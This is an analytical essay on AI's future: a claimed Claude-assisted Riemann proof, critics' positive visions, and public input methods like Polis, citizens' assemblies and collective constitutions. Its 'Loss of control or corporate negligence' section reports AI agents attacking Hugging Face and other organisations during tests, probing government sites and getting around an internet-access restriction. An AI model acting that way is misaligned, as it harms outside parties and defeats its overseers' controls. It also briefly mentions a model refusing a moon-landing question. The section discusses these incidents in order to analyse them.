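The proof has much better support than Musk's claim. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who announced it on 20 November, released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so Common Dreams was out of date when it described the proof as unverified. Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic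 researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, report that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also verified it on his own computer. Alpöge's colleagues then cut the code from about 17 million lines to about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein, a University of Waterloo mathematician, found no errors in the shorter version, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

As of early December, no human fully understood the proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute hadn't decided whether to award its $1 million prize. Mathematicians were still checking OpenAI's September claim to have solved another of the institute's prize problems, on the flow of fluids, though that proof appeared correct to them.

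A correct proof shows extraordinary ability in mathematics alone, which isn't enough for superintelligence. Unlike in most fields, a computer can check an answer in mathematics in a day. Nobody can check a new school curriculum or a peace plan that way. Alpöge says he steered the project towards a promising approach before Claude outpaced him. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that the mathematician Nestor Guillen told AFP the exchange showed AI working "more like a tool" and helped to dispel the idea of a "machine god". Brian Conrey, a specialist on the problem, didn't think any human had been about to find the proof, which could be true even if Guillen is right.

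Wang wrote in his post, as quoted by TheWrap, that what now keeps AI from greatly surpassing people in every field is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". These are the kind of bottlenecks Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Wang seems to expect AI to get past them soon, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to take decades. Another mathematical breakthrough wouldn't settle which view is right, because it would only be further evidence of an ability Wang thinks AI already has.

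### Loss of control or corporate negligence

In 2026, AI agents acted against outside organisations without authorisation several times. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The Associated Press later reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government sites.

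Some people see these incidents as a loss of control. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. This sub-goal served their assignment, but the test's designers never intended it, much as Bostrom would predict. OpenAI didn't establish that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. There is some evidence that the problem is growing. The Next Web reported that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, an early version of Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. The institute tested Astra without some of the model's usual safeguards, so the public version may behave better.

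Others see corporate negligence. The companies chose to test dangerous skills and failed to isolate the tests from other people's systems. When a chemical company's tank leaks chlorine, we usually ask who inspected the tank and who will pay for the damage, rather than say that chlorine has escaped human control. On this reading, talk of rogue machines suits the companies because it makes an ordinary management failure sound like a mysterious natural event.

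The two readings are compatible, since careless people often lose control of things, but they suggest different remedies. If the problem is negligence, inspections and liability might be enough, and companies could keep developing the technology. If nobody knows how to contain such agents reliably, a careful company would have the same accidents, and the case for stopping would be stronger.

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that control without alignment doesn't seem particularly hard. The incidents count against this claim only if the companies had applied good controls, and Anthropic's badly configured tests suggest that at least one of them hadn't. OpenAI's case became harder to attribute to carelessness in September, when an agent got around a restriction on internet access after the company had strengthened its safeguards. One more lapse could still be carelessness, but that explanation would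 no longer be convincing if agents repeatedly escaped from systems that independent experts had inspected and approved.

Bender and Hanna's description of language models as text machines doesn't help much here, because text can do real damage when a computer executes it as instructions. Their complaint about power is harder to answer. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and it would have the same grievance whether an uncontrollable machine or a careless engineer caused the damage.

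## The argument for positive visions of AI

Ozy Brennan, who defended effective altruists against the TESCREAL label, criticizes Émile Torres for offering few specifics about the future Torres wants, a complaint that applies to many critics of the AI industry. Transhumanists can describe the future they want in detail, from settling other star systems to giving people the ability to fly. Torres writes about deliberative democracy, Indigenous wisdom and humility towards nature, a vision Brennan calls "opaque at best". Torres has also called for slowing or even halting technological innovation. Brennan allows that Torres may not mean this literally, but thinks a more specific account would have to explain what happens to premature babies in intensive care.

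Other critics have tried to offer a positive vision, meaning a concrete account of a good future with AI and of the institutions that would produce it. A promise that AI will benefit everyone doesn't qualify, because it doesn't rule out any particular future or give people anything to act on.

### Why critics might need an alternative

The argument for positive visions is roughly as follows.

1. Visions of the future influence what investors fund, what researchers study and which laws governments pass.
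2. Criticism can discredit a vision, but it doesn't give these people anything else to fund, study or legislate for.
3. Without an alternative, they will carry on with the vision they already have.
4. Critics who want a different outcome therefore need to propose concrete alternatives.

Research on sociotechnical imaginaries supports the first step. Joel Lehman, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, and Amanda Ngo, a coach formerly at the AI company Elicit, defend the second in The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*. They doubt that people can deal with a powerful technology just by "mitigating harms", because the technology changes the institutions people are trying to protect. A school can ban AI from pupils' essays, for example, but its pupils will still graduate into a world full of AI. The ban doesn't settle what school should now be for, so somebody has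 to decide that, and Lehman and Ngo suggest aims including critical thinking and civic responsibility.

The third step is true only some of the time. A city council deciding whether the police may use facial recognition can say no, and the police will carry on as before. But a ministry that has already committed $1 billion to AI has to spend it on something, and a critic who only objects to the leading companies' plans hasn't told it what to buy. So critics need an alternative mainly when people are choosing between uses of AI and can't reject it altogether.

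The industry's vision may also be less complete than Brennan suggests. An article in The New Republic complains that technology leaders promise ordinary people a digital nirvana or warn them of doom. They rarely describe practical uses, such as an assistant that helps someone's mother ask her neurosurgeon good questions. The article suggests that this vagueness suits the companies, because people who expected particular improvements could hold them to account. Amodei's long essay does describe such improvements, at least in medicine.

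Some people who worry about catastrophe have also noticed the lack of positive visions. In *Positive visions for AI*, Rudolf and Florence write that visions of AI's benefits have shrunk as the technology has come closer. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, says in *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* that such visions are "in short supply". If the industry is ahead mainly because it has more money, a more detailed alternative won't be enough to compete with it.

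### Wellbeing, just work and local control

Lehman and Ngo want developers to build AI that improves people's wellbeing. They find no agreement about what wellbeing is. Some philosophers identify it with pleasure and others with getting what one wants, while some psychologists emphasise needs such as autonomy and competence. Lehman and Ngo proceed without a definition because people broadly agree on many of its ingredients, including close relationships and meaningful work. They propose finding out what kind of future people want, measuring how AI affects wellbeing, training models to support it, and using those models in areas such as education and mental health.

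Their most detailed example is autonomy, which they would measure at four levels.

- *Impact:* Surveys ask whether users feel empowered and achieve their goals.
- *Usage:* Further questions show how people use the system, such as whether they have handed over tasks they found meaningful.
- *Behaviour:* Testers check whether the system asks questions that help users think or simply supplies answers.
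- *Capability:* A benchmark tests whether the underlying model can judge how skilled a user is.

Researchers would then look for links between the levels. For instance, if people who automated meaningful tasks felt less in control of their lives, developers could change which tasks the system offered to take over.

In *AI for Just Work* (2025), Jin, Vincent and Hamarneh, computer scientists at Simon Fraser University in Canada, object that their field treats replacing people as its obvious purpose. They propose three alternative assumptions: that AI models always simplify the world and depend on human labour and natural resources, that nobody should devalue workers or their work, and that ethical values come before productivity. They derive four requirements for AI research from these assumptions.

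- Researchers should start from a real problem and test the system where people will use it.
- They should study a system's limitations as thoroughly as its strengths.
- People should be able to refuse both the system and the collection of their data.
- Designers should try to increase workers' rights and power.

The last requirement relies on an economic argument by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Average productivity is output per worker, and marginal productivity is the output one more worker would add. If a factory installs machines that double its output with the same staff, average productivity doubles. But if another worker would add nothing, the owner has no reason to hire or to raise wages. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that workers benefit when technology gives them new things to do and they have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the proceeds.

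Jin and colleagues apply their requirements to software that generates artificial medical images. Developers would have to label every output so that nobody mistook it for a patient's scan. They would also have to start with a real medical problem and evaluate the software in clinics. The people affected by the software would get a checklist for questioning whether they need it. This is far more specific than most statements of AI ethics. But Jin and colleagues count users, other stakeholders and the public as "workers", so the demand for more worker power doesn't help resolve conflicts between radiographers and patients. The hope of creating new tasks at which people outperform machines also becomes harder to fulfil as AI improves.

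O'Sullivan cares most about who owns and governs AI. His examples include Indigenous organisations that treat data as a collective resource, such as the First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada and Te Mana Raraunga in New Zealand. Unions have negotiated clauses on algorithmic management and begun to build data trusts under workers' control. He also mentions feminist and disability-led projects on care and access, small systems for health and farming in poorer countries, and low-power models that communities host themselves. He calls these "concrete infrastructures", but he names only the two organisations and reports no results, so his list mainly shows what people are attempting.

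Lehman and Ngo would mostly leave today's companies in charge but give them better goals. Jin and colleagues would change how researchers choose and judge their projects, although they also mention public or worker ownership as a deeper remedy. O'Sullivan would move control to communities, workers and public bodies, who could still build harmful systems.

### A test for any vision

In *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010), the American sociologist Erik Olin Wright proposed judging alternatives to capitalism by whether they are desirable, viable and achievable. Two further questions are useful for judging visions of AI, because a chief executive could write one that met all three criteria but gave no one else a say.

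- *Desirable:* Would this be a good way to live, leaving aside whether anyone could bring it about?
- *Viable:* If people set it up, would it have the intended results and keep having them?
- *Achievable:* Is there a way to get there, given who would resist?
- *Authorship:* Who wrote it, and whom did they consult?
- *Revision:* Who can change it if it goes wrong?

Keeping the first three questions separate prevents a common confusion. People often call a proposal unrealistic without saying whether it would fail if tried or whether powerful people would keep it from being tried.

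Lehman and Ngo's proposal does well on desirability, since few people would object to AI that strengthened friendships and left users more capable. Lehman and Ngo expect communities to disagree about the details, and suggest that each could give its AI a different written set of principles. This may not respect differences within a community. A teenager who wants to leave a strict religious community, for example, may get poor advice from an AI that follows the elders' idea of flourishing.

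Viability is less certain, because the whole plan depends on measurement. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell have proved a result about systems that maximise a measure covering only some of the independent things a person cares about. As Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, explain it, under mild assumptions such a system will eventually make the person worse off without limit, because it sacrifices what the measure omits to get more of what it includes. An app that maximised enjoyment and learning but ignored sleep might keep its users up all night.

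Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the same proof applies if the omitted things matter to different people. Anyone whose interests a system ignores may end up worse off than before. So an argument from technical AI safety also supports including marginalised groups. Participants at the workshop where he presented the proof questioned how well it fits real systems, since the things people care about are rarely independent; better sleep, for example, also helps people learn.

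Lehman and Ngo warn that a measure of wellbeing that leaves out autonomy could produce AI that keeps people happy by making their decisions for them. They therefore want to use many imperfect measures, revise them often, and avoid using any of them as a direct target. But they also want developers to compete on wellbeing benchmarks and train models on wellbeing-based feedback, which would turn at least some measures into targets. Independent researchers could partly solve this by running long-term surveys that developers couldn't use in training.

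The proposal is weakest on how it would be achieved. On the podcast AXRP (2025), Lehman described fears that companion apps such as Replika will satisfy market demand by saying whatever makes users feel good, without helping them connect with other people. He and Ngo hope that a successful example elsewhere would persuade the large AI companies to change. They point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to help train it. The method spread across the industry after OpenAI applied it to language models. But it made chatbots more useful and therefore easier to sell, whereas a companion app that encouraged lonely users to make friends might lose them as customers. Lehman and Ngo accept that companies may need pressure from regulators or campaigners, and suggest publishing outside audits of how products affect wellbeing.

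The essay's two writers say they are closer to AI than to the study of human flourishing, and they want citizens and experts from many fields to help develop the vision. They say less about revising it. A community could write new principles for a model, but the company that owned it could reject them or withdraw the service. An audit would let outsiders complain about this but would not give them the power to reverse it.

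### Replacing the catastrophe story or adding to it

Critics also have to decide how to respond to warnings of catastrophe. Gebru and Torres would replace the goal of AGI with *well-scoped* systems, which have a defined purpose that engineers can test. For example, a system that detects tuberculosis in adults' chest X-rays takes a known kind of input and makes known kinds of errors that engineers can count. They can test it on X-rays from the clinics that will use it, and doctors will know not to rely on it for children. If everyone built only such systems, nobody would need the AI companies to guard humanity against AGI.

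A system with a narrow purpose is easier to test, but the purpose may still be a bad one. O'Sullivan points out that today's surveillance tools need only pattern matching, and a program that identifies protesters by their faces is well scoped. The approach also requires everyone to cooperate. If one company kept pursuing AGI, advocates of well-scoped systems would need some way to stop it, and fear of catastrophe is one of the strongest reasons for a government to step in.

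Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, would keep the idea of AI safety and widen it. In a 2023 *Science* editorial, summarised in Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), they argue that technical research can't settle how to hold AI companies accountable or how to govern a technology that may transform society. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes the aim as placing a technical system's risks within the social systems around it. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, engineers could ask why the agents weren't properly isolated. Under Lazar and Nelson's approach, investigators would also ask who had the authority to postpone the test and what they would have lost by doing so.

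This approach gives researchers who disagree about superintelligence something to work on together. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds "significant overlap" in the outcomes the different camps want, despite past conflict over priorities. But Tech Policy Press's *The Siren Song of AI Safety* warns that grouping every concern under "safe AI" could narrow the range of solutions. Officials may settle for technical standards and reporting requirements without addressing the surveillance and the decline in workers' power that make AI profitable. That is a real risk, since a company could pass every safety test and still use its software to monitor staff.

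The Statement on Superintelligence combines the fear of catastrophe with a demand for public consent. The Future of Life Institute published it on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public also gives its "strong" support. Superintelligence would therefore remain prohibited if scientists considered it safe but the public didn't want it. This gives the signatories common ground with critics who object that company leaders have no mandate.

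More than 50,000 people have signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists signatories as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Acemoglu also signed. The institute released a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and only 5% supported the current, unregulated pace of development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 64% figure is a better measure of opposition, because people who don't support the current pace may want something else or have no opinion.

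The statement doesn't specify how to measure public buy-in. A government could use a referendum or opinion polls, which might give different results. It is also unclear which public has to agree, since a superintelligence built in California would affect people in Kenya. The statement contains no positive vision, but Hardin says its supporters want controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. That is close to what Gebru and Torres recommend, though they reject much of the thinking behind the institute's work.

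In a September 2026 column for The Progressive, left-wing campaigners argue that AI could worsen war, inequality and authoritarian rule, and that it could also escape control. They see these concerns as compatible, because even an AI system that perfectly obeyed a dictator would be dangerous. They demand a moratorium on new computing capacity for training the largest models until enforceable standards exist for safety, transparency and environmental protection. They also want developers to be licensed, open to inspection and legally liable for preventable harm. They take the industry's warnings seriously but reject its claim that "only the industry can save us".

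Adding positive visions of AI to the catastrophe story seems wiser than replacing it. If the danger is real, critics who dismissed it would have given up one of their best arguments for restraining the companies. If it isn't, licences and inspections would still help with other problems. The experiments on public concern also give little reason to expect that mentioning extinction will make people forget about discrimination. The main risk is that a frightened government might give emergency powers to a few officials or companies, and demanding public consent guards against this only if someone creates a procedure for obtaining it.

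### Objections to the argument

Some critics would reply that they don't have to propose an alternative. A resident who notices cracks in a bridge can ask the council to close it without designing a new one. This is a good answer to Brennan on Torres's criticisms, because a claim about eugenics or unpaid labour is no less true when the person making it has no plan for the future. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining*, a 2025 taxonomy of challenges to the idea that AI is inevitable, treats refusal as a form of action alongside imagining something different. Jin and colleagues also defend refusal. They argue that people can give informed consent to a system only if they can also refuse it, and that designers who know people can refuse have a reason to consult them early.

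Anyone who calls for a halt to technological innovation is making a proposal and should explain its consequences, including what would replace treatments that people rely on. The same applies to a critic who wants to close a service that some people need. A hospital loses little by turning down software that generates artificial scans, but a deaf student who depends on automatic captions needs to know what she will get instead.

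Another objection is that many small visions may never combine into anything larger. Belief in AGI coordinates investors, engineers and officials who have never met, because it gives them a shared goal. O'Sullivan's examples lack that advantage, and some of them could conflict. People who want fewer large computing centres may oppose people who want the public to own them. The 2025 taxonomy calls for "a plurality of resistances" within a collective effort, but that doesn't resolve disagreements over whether to build a data centre.

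However, people can cooperate without sharing a vision. A farming cooperative and a nurses' union could both support a legal right to inspect software that manages workers, even if they agree on little else. Bannon and Rice presumably want very different societies, yet both could sign a one-sentence statement about superintelligence. People with different visions can agree more easily on limits and rights than on how to spend money. But a coalition that agrees only on what to forbid will leave the companies to choose what to build, which is the problem positive visions were meant to solve.

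The most serious objection is that local projects don't restrain a developer of dangerous systems. Even if a Māori organisation governs its own data well, a company in California can still train a model that nobody can control. O'Sullivan partly fills this gap in his list by suggesting that developers should have to demonstrate safety before releasing a system, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Neither measure follows from the local projects, and both require states to use their power over companies.

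Local decisions may still have some effect on large developers. The Progressive's campaigners point out that the biggest models depend on data centres, which need land, permits, electricity and water. A county that refuses a permit can delay a company, but the company may find another county or country that wants the tax revenue. Even a national moratorium on new capacity would leave existing data centres running, and developers could keep improving their models by using the same chips more efficiently. To prevent that, governments would have to limit training itself and agree on the limit with other countries, as Sanders proposes to do by treaty.

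## Letting citizens set rules for AI systems

People who want AI development to wait for public approval need a procedure for finding out what the public would approve. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) see such procedures as part of a different goal for the whole field, which is to build technology that helps people with different views cooperate rather than a single machine that is more intelligent than they are.

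### The pluralist programme

Siddarth and colleagues find three commitments in the plans of the leading AI companies. The companies measure success by whether a machine matches or surpasses people (*competition*), and they want it to work without human help (*autonomy*). These lead to a third, *centralization*. If a machine counts as more intelligent the less it relies on people, a company makes progress by spending more money and computing power on it while involving fewer people. As an example, they say Microsoft, where some of them worked, invested $1 billion through OpenAI in the language model GPT-3, which about 150 employees developed.

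Critics compare letting a small group of engineers set the goals of AI systems to Soviet central planning, which failed partly because planners in Moscow couldn't know enough about conditions elsewhere. The comparison weakens as AI improves, since a very capable system could take in far more local information than a Soviet ministry. But someone would still have to choose the system's goals, and engineers have no special authority to do that.

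Their alternative, "digital plurality", also has three commitments. Technology should complement people's abilities (*complementarity*), help them choose goals together (*participation*), and consist of many projects that build on one another (*mutualism*). They point out that this approach has worked before. The engineer Douglas Engelbart, worried by early enthusiasm for AI, founded a rival project in 1962 to augment human intellect. Six years later his team demonstrated windows and the computer mouse. Wikipedia is a later example.

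Their most ambitious example is Taiwan, where student protesters demanded a more open government and a group of civic hackers called g0v built online tools for finding consensus. One of the hackers, Audrey Tang, became the country's first digital minister. Siddarth and colleagues report that more than half of Taiwan's 24 million people have used two of the resulting platforms, though they don't say how many of them debated policy. Tang and the economist Glen Weyl, one of the paper's co-authors, later developed the programme in their book *Plurality*.

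Siddarth and colleagues admit that they can't measure the combined value of these projects. The examples show that tools for cooperation can be very useful, but not that they could replace everything people hope to get from AGI. Engelbart's success also didn't stop people from trying to build AGI. The programme's most useful claim is that ordinary people can help set technology's goals, and others have since tested this claim on AI.

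### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen partly by lottery, who study a public question and make recommendations. It tries to find out what people would think after hearing the evidence and one another's reasons, whereas an opinion poll records what they already think. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), which proposes using assemblies to govern personal data, describes many of the usual arrangements. A typical process has six steps.

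1. *Selection.* Organisers invite a large random sample of the population. From those who volunteer, they choose a group that resembles the population in characteristics such as age and gender. At least 40 assemblies have used one algorithm designed to make this choice fair.
2. *Information.* Members learn about the subject and ask questions. Organisers plan the seating so that people with different backgrounds and attitudes sit together.
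3. *Proposals.* Members discuss what should happen and draft recommendations, or consider options that the organisers have prepared.
4. *Voting.* Each member votes on each proposal.
5. *Aggregation.* A rule turns the votes into a result. Many assemblies pass on only the recommendations that more than 75% of members support, so a proposal with 70% support would go no further.
6. *Response.* In Ireland, a parliamentary committee reviews the recommendations and reports to the government. A government may reject them but has to give reasons.

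Whoever runs a step in the process can influence the result. Organisers who choose the experts, for instance, influence what members regard as the main problem. The rule for counting votes can also determine which proposal wins.

### Polis and its consensus score

Polis is an open-source platform that lets thousands of people take part in an online discussion. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They can't reply to one another directly, which gives them less opportunity to quarrel but also to explain their views.

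Software then sorts the participants into opinion groups by how they voted. It places people with similar votes near each other on a two-dimensional map and looks for clusters. For each statement, it estimates the probability that a random member of each group would agree, and multiplies these probabilities together:

consensus(s) = P(agree with s in group 1) × P(agree with s in group 2) × …

The score is 1 if everyone in every group agrees, and 0 if nobody in one of the groups does. Suppose there are two groups, one with 80% of the voters and the other with 20%. If everyone in the larger group agrees and nobody in the smaller group does, the score is 0, even though 80% of the voters agree.

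| | Agreement in the large group | Agreement in the small group | Agreement overall | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% | 20% | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Statement B | 65% | 60% | 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 60% = 64% | 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39 |

Statement A would win a majority vote, but statement B has the higher consensus score because most people in both groups can accept it. The score doesn't depend on the size of the groups, so B would still score higher if the small group had only 2% of the voters.

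This scoring method protects minorities from being outvoted on everything, but it protects every opinion group equally. If a tenth of participants wanted a chatbot to insult immigrants and voted together often enough to form a group, they could block a rule against it, while immigrants whose votes were spread across the groups would get no special protection. The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. A statement with 90% agreement in every group scores 0.81 with two groups but only 0.59 with five, so scores from different discussions aren't comparable. And because divisive statements score badly, the highest-scoring ones may be rather bland.

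### A constitution written by the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge possible answers. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe how they replaced Anthropic's list with one from the public.

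The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match for race because the survey company didn't track it, and they left out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because such participants had caused problems in a trial run. The discussion began with 21 example statements chosen by the researchers. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275.

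The software found two opinion groups. The researchers took the statements with the highest consensus scores until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, which means every statement chosen had at least 72% agreement in both groups.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. That is too simple, because statement A in the example above would have failed badly despite having the support of 76% of voters. But the objection has some force for people who don't form an opinion group of their own. If the same 10% of each group lost every vote, the winning statements would still score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and count as consensus.

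Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The two models scored about equally on language and mathematics tests, and people found them about equally helpful. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

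These results show that a company can use public rules without making its product worse, but Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether the model followed them. The public also didn't decide what the model should do when principles such as impartiality and avoiding offence conflict, so that choice was left to the model.

Anthropic made little use of the public's list. *The Claude 3 Model Family* reports that in 2024 the company added one principle from the list to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, which was that they should be understanding of disabled people and accessible to them. Most of the other principles had not changed since May 2023. The choice of principles now matters more, because *Claude's new constitution* gives the document an even more central role in training.

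### OpenAI's consultation in 2025

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, without reading the document itself. Each of them saw five to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices.

An OpenAI model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed with the model most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If it counts how often a person and the model put two answers in the same order, guessing would produce 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model had learned from human preferences, so some of the agreement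 may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. It gave public reasons for some of its rejections, much as an Irish government would, but voluntarily. It never asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. It also warned that it was less likely to change rules higher in its hierarchy, especially those that override the wishes of users and other developers, so the public had the least influence over these rules.

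OpenAI had a reasonable argument for keeping the final decision. Someone judging a single answer may see no harm in a persuasive political message, but the company has to consider what would happen if a campaign generated a million of them. This is a good reason to give participants more information and time, or to let independent experts review their proposals, but a weaker reason to let the company review proposals about its own conduct.

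### Taiwan's assembly on online information

Taiwan's government consulted citizens about rules for companies. Tang says that fraudulent advertisements with deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings) had become common by 2024, but that the government didn't want to censor the internet. In a talk archived by SayIt, Tang says officials texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what people should do about the problem. Thousands volunteered to join an assembly, and the organisers chose 447 of them.

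The assembly met online on 23 March 2024. It was organised by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs and a Taiwanese university, according to the lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*. Participants watched short videos, discussed policy options in small groups on Stanford's platform, and answered the same survey before and after. One question was whether large platforms should regulate themselves more strictly or the government should supervise them. Tang says that AI only facilitated the discussions, and that people had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea could go further.

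The ministry's figures, quoted on the Japanese page *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している*, show strong support for action. After the discussion, 85.3% agreed that large platforms should bear the main responsibility for improving the integrity of information, and 85.5% wanted substantial fines for platforms that damaged it by misusing AI. But support for these measures had been 3.2 and 4.4 percentage points higher, respectively, before the discussion. Deliberation made people slightly more cautious, and an ordinary poll would already have shown the government that nearly 90% wanted fines. The assembly may have been more useful for showing that most people still supported both measures after an afternoon of counterarguments.

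It is less clear how well the participants represented the country. Tang describes them as statistically the same as the wider population. But according to Participedia, a database of public participation projects, 12 of the 44 groups consisted of people who worked in digital fields. If the groups were similar in size, they made up about 27% of the participants, presumably far more than their share of the population. People who answer a government text message may also trust the government more than those who don't, and choosing volunteers by age and region doesn't correct for that.

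In SayIt's *Conversation with UK Policy Lab and TPX* (2024), a ministry official mentions the assembly and a meeting on the reliability of AI and responsibility for it. In July 2024 Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that makes online platforms verify who is paying for advertisements. The assembly may have helped, but fraud was already a major political issue and most voters wanted action, so the timing doesn't show that the law depended on the assembly.

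### An AI mediator

An assembly is expensive, and its members can't hear from thousands of people in a day. To help with this, researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, 2024) reports how it performed.

Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system presents the statement that does best in this simulated vote. Members then criticise it, and the system revises it in response.

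In experiments involving 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. This was a modest advantage over the 50% we would expect if they had no preference. Groups were less divided after working with the AI, but people who simply shared their opinions were not. The researchers found the same pattern in a citizens' assembly whose members resembled the country's population.

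The AI's statements presented the majority's position better than the human ones did, but included the minority's about equally well. So a group could become more united around a statement that included the minority's position no better than a human-written one. A group can also agree on a bad decision. AI systems can be more persuasive than debate champions, and a company that controlled an AI mediator could use it to move many groups towards the company's preferred opinion. Participants would struggle to notice this, because each would see only one discussion.

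*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, raises a different concern, that AI should support the human relationships in a democratic discussion. Neighbours who argue about a new road may learn to trust one another even if they never agree, and they would miss that chance if they only sent comments to a machine. But where people would otherwise not talk, a machine that passes comments between them might be a good start.

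The statements came from an experiment, and no authority had to act on them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that, despite much speculation, researchers have done relatively little to test how well such tools work.

### Sending an AI in one's place

Some researchers now want AI to take part in the discussion on people's behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents do this. The paper argues that people have to be present even when an AI mediates, so their limited time still restricts how many can join in. An agent that knew someone's views could attend many discussions at once.

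*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods of gathering public input with 746 people, who had to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. In the first, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other members of the public. In the second, an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed the participant and wrote the policy.

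Most people preferred taking part themselves to having an agent, and having an agent to relying on the single AI. Agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. Each direct discussion included only one human, so the study shows how people feel about debating with machines but can't show what they would lose by no longer debating with one another.

Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions among agents that represented invented people, to find out what gave an agent influence. They measured how closely the group's final budget matched the one each person wanted. The match is 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the two budgets. If a person wanted to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group settled on 25/25/25/25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so the match is 80.

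Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative, if they stated their preferences in numbers, or if they spoke later. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least. If people chose their own agents, those who could afford a better model, or knew how to give it better instructions, might get more of what they wanted. Human assemblies have a similar problem with confident speakers, but a facilitator can ask them to let someone else talk. Organisers could reduce the differences between agents by giving everyone the same model and limiting the length of messages.

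Agents may also be too agreeable. When Anthis and colleagues asked them to write a policy on groups of AI agents, with no budget to divide, the agents agreed at the earliest opportunity in all 1,000 discussions. Real citizens would probably have disagreed about something. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human participation, not replace it. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) similarly calls for AI assistance to be optional and transparent, and for the platforms that provide it to be independently evaluated.

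### Who sets the question

The organisers of each exercise set the limits of what the public could decide. Anthropic's invitation was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to its *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Nobody could vote against building the chatbot or ask the company to develop its models more slowly. Moderators also removed the suggestion that AI should report illegal activity, because changing the constitution couldn't give the model that ability. This was sensible given the purpose of the exercise, but it limited participants to things the company already knew how to do. OpenAI similarly chose the requests that its participants saw.

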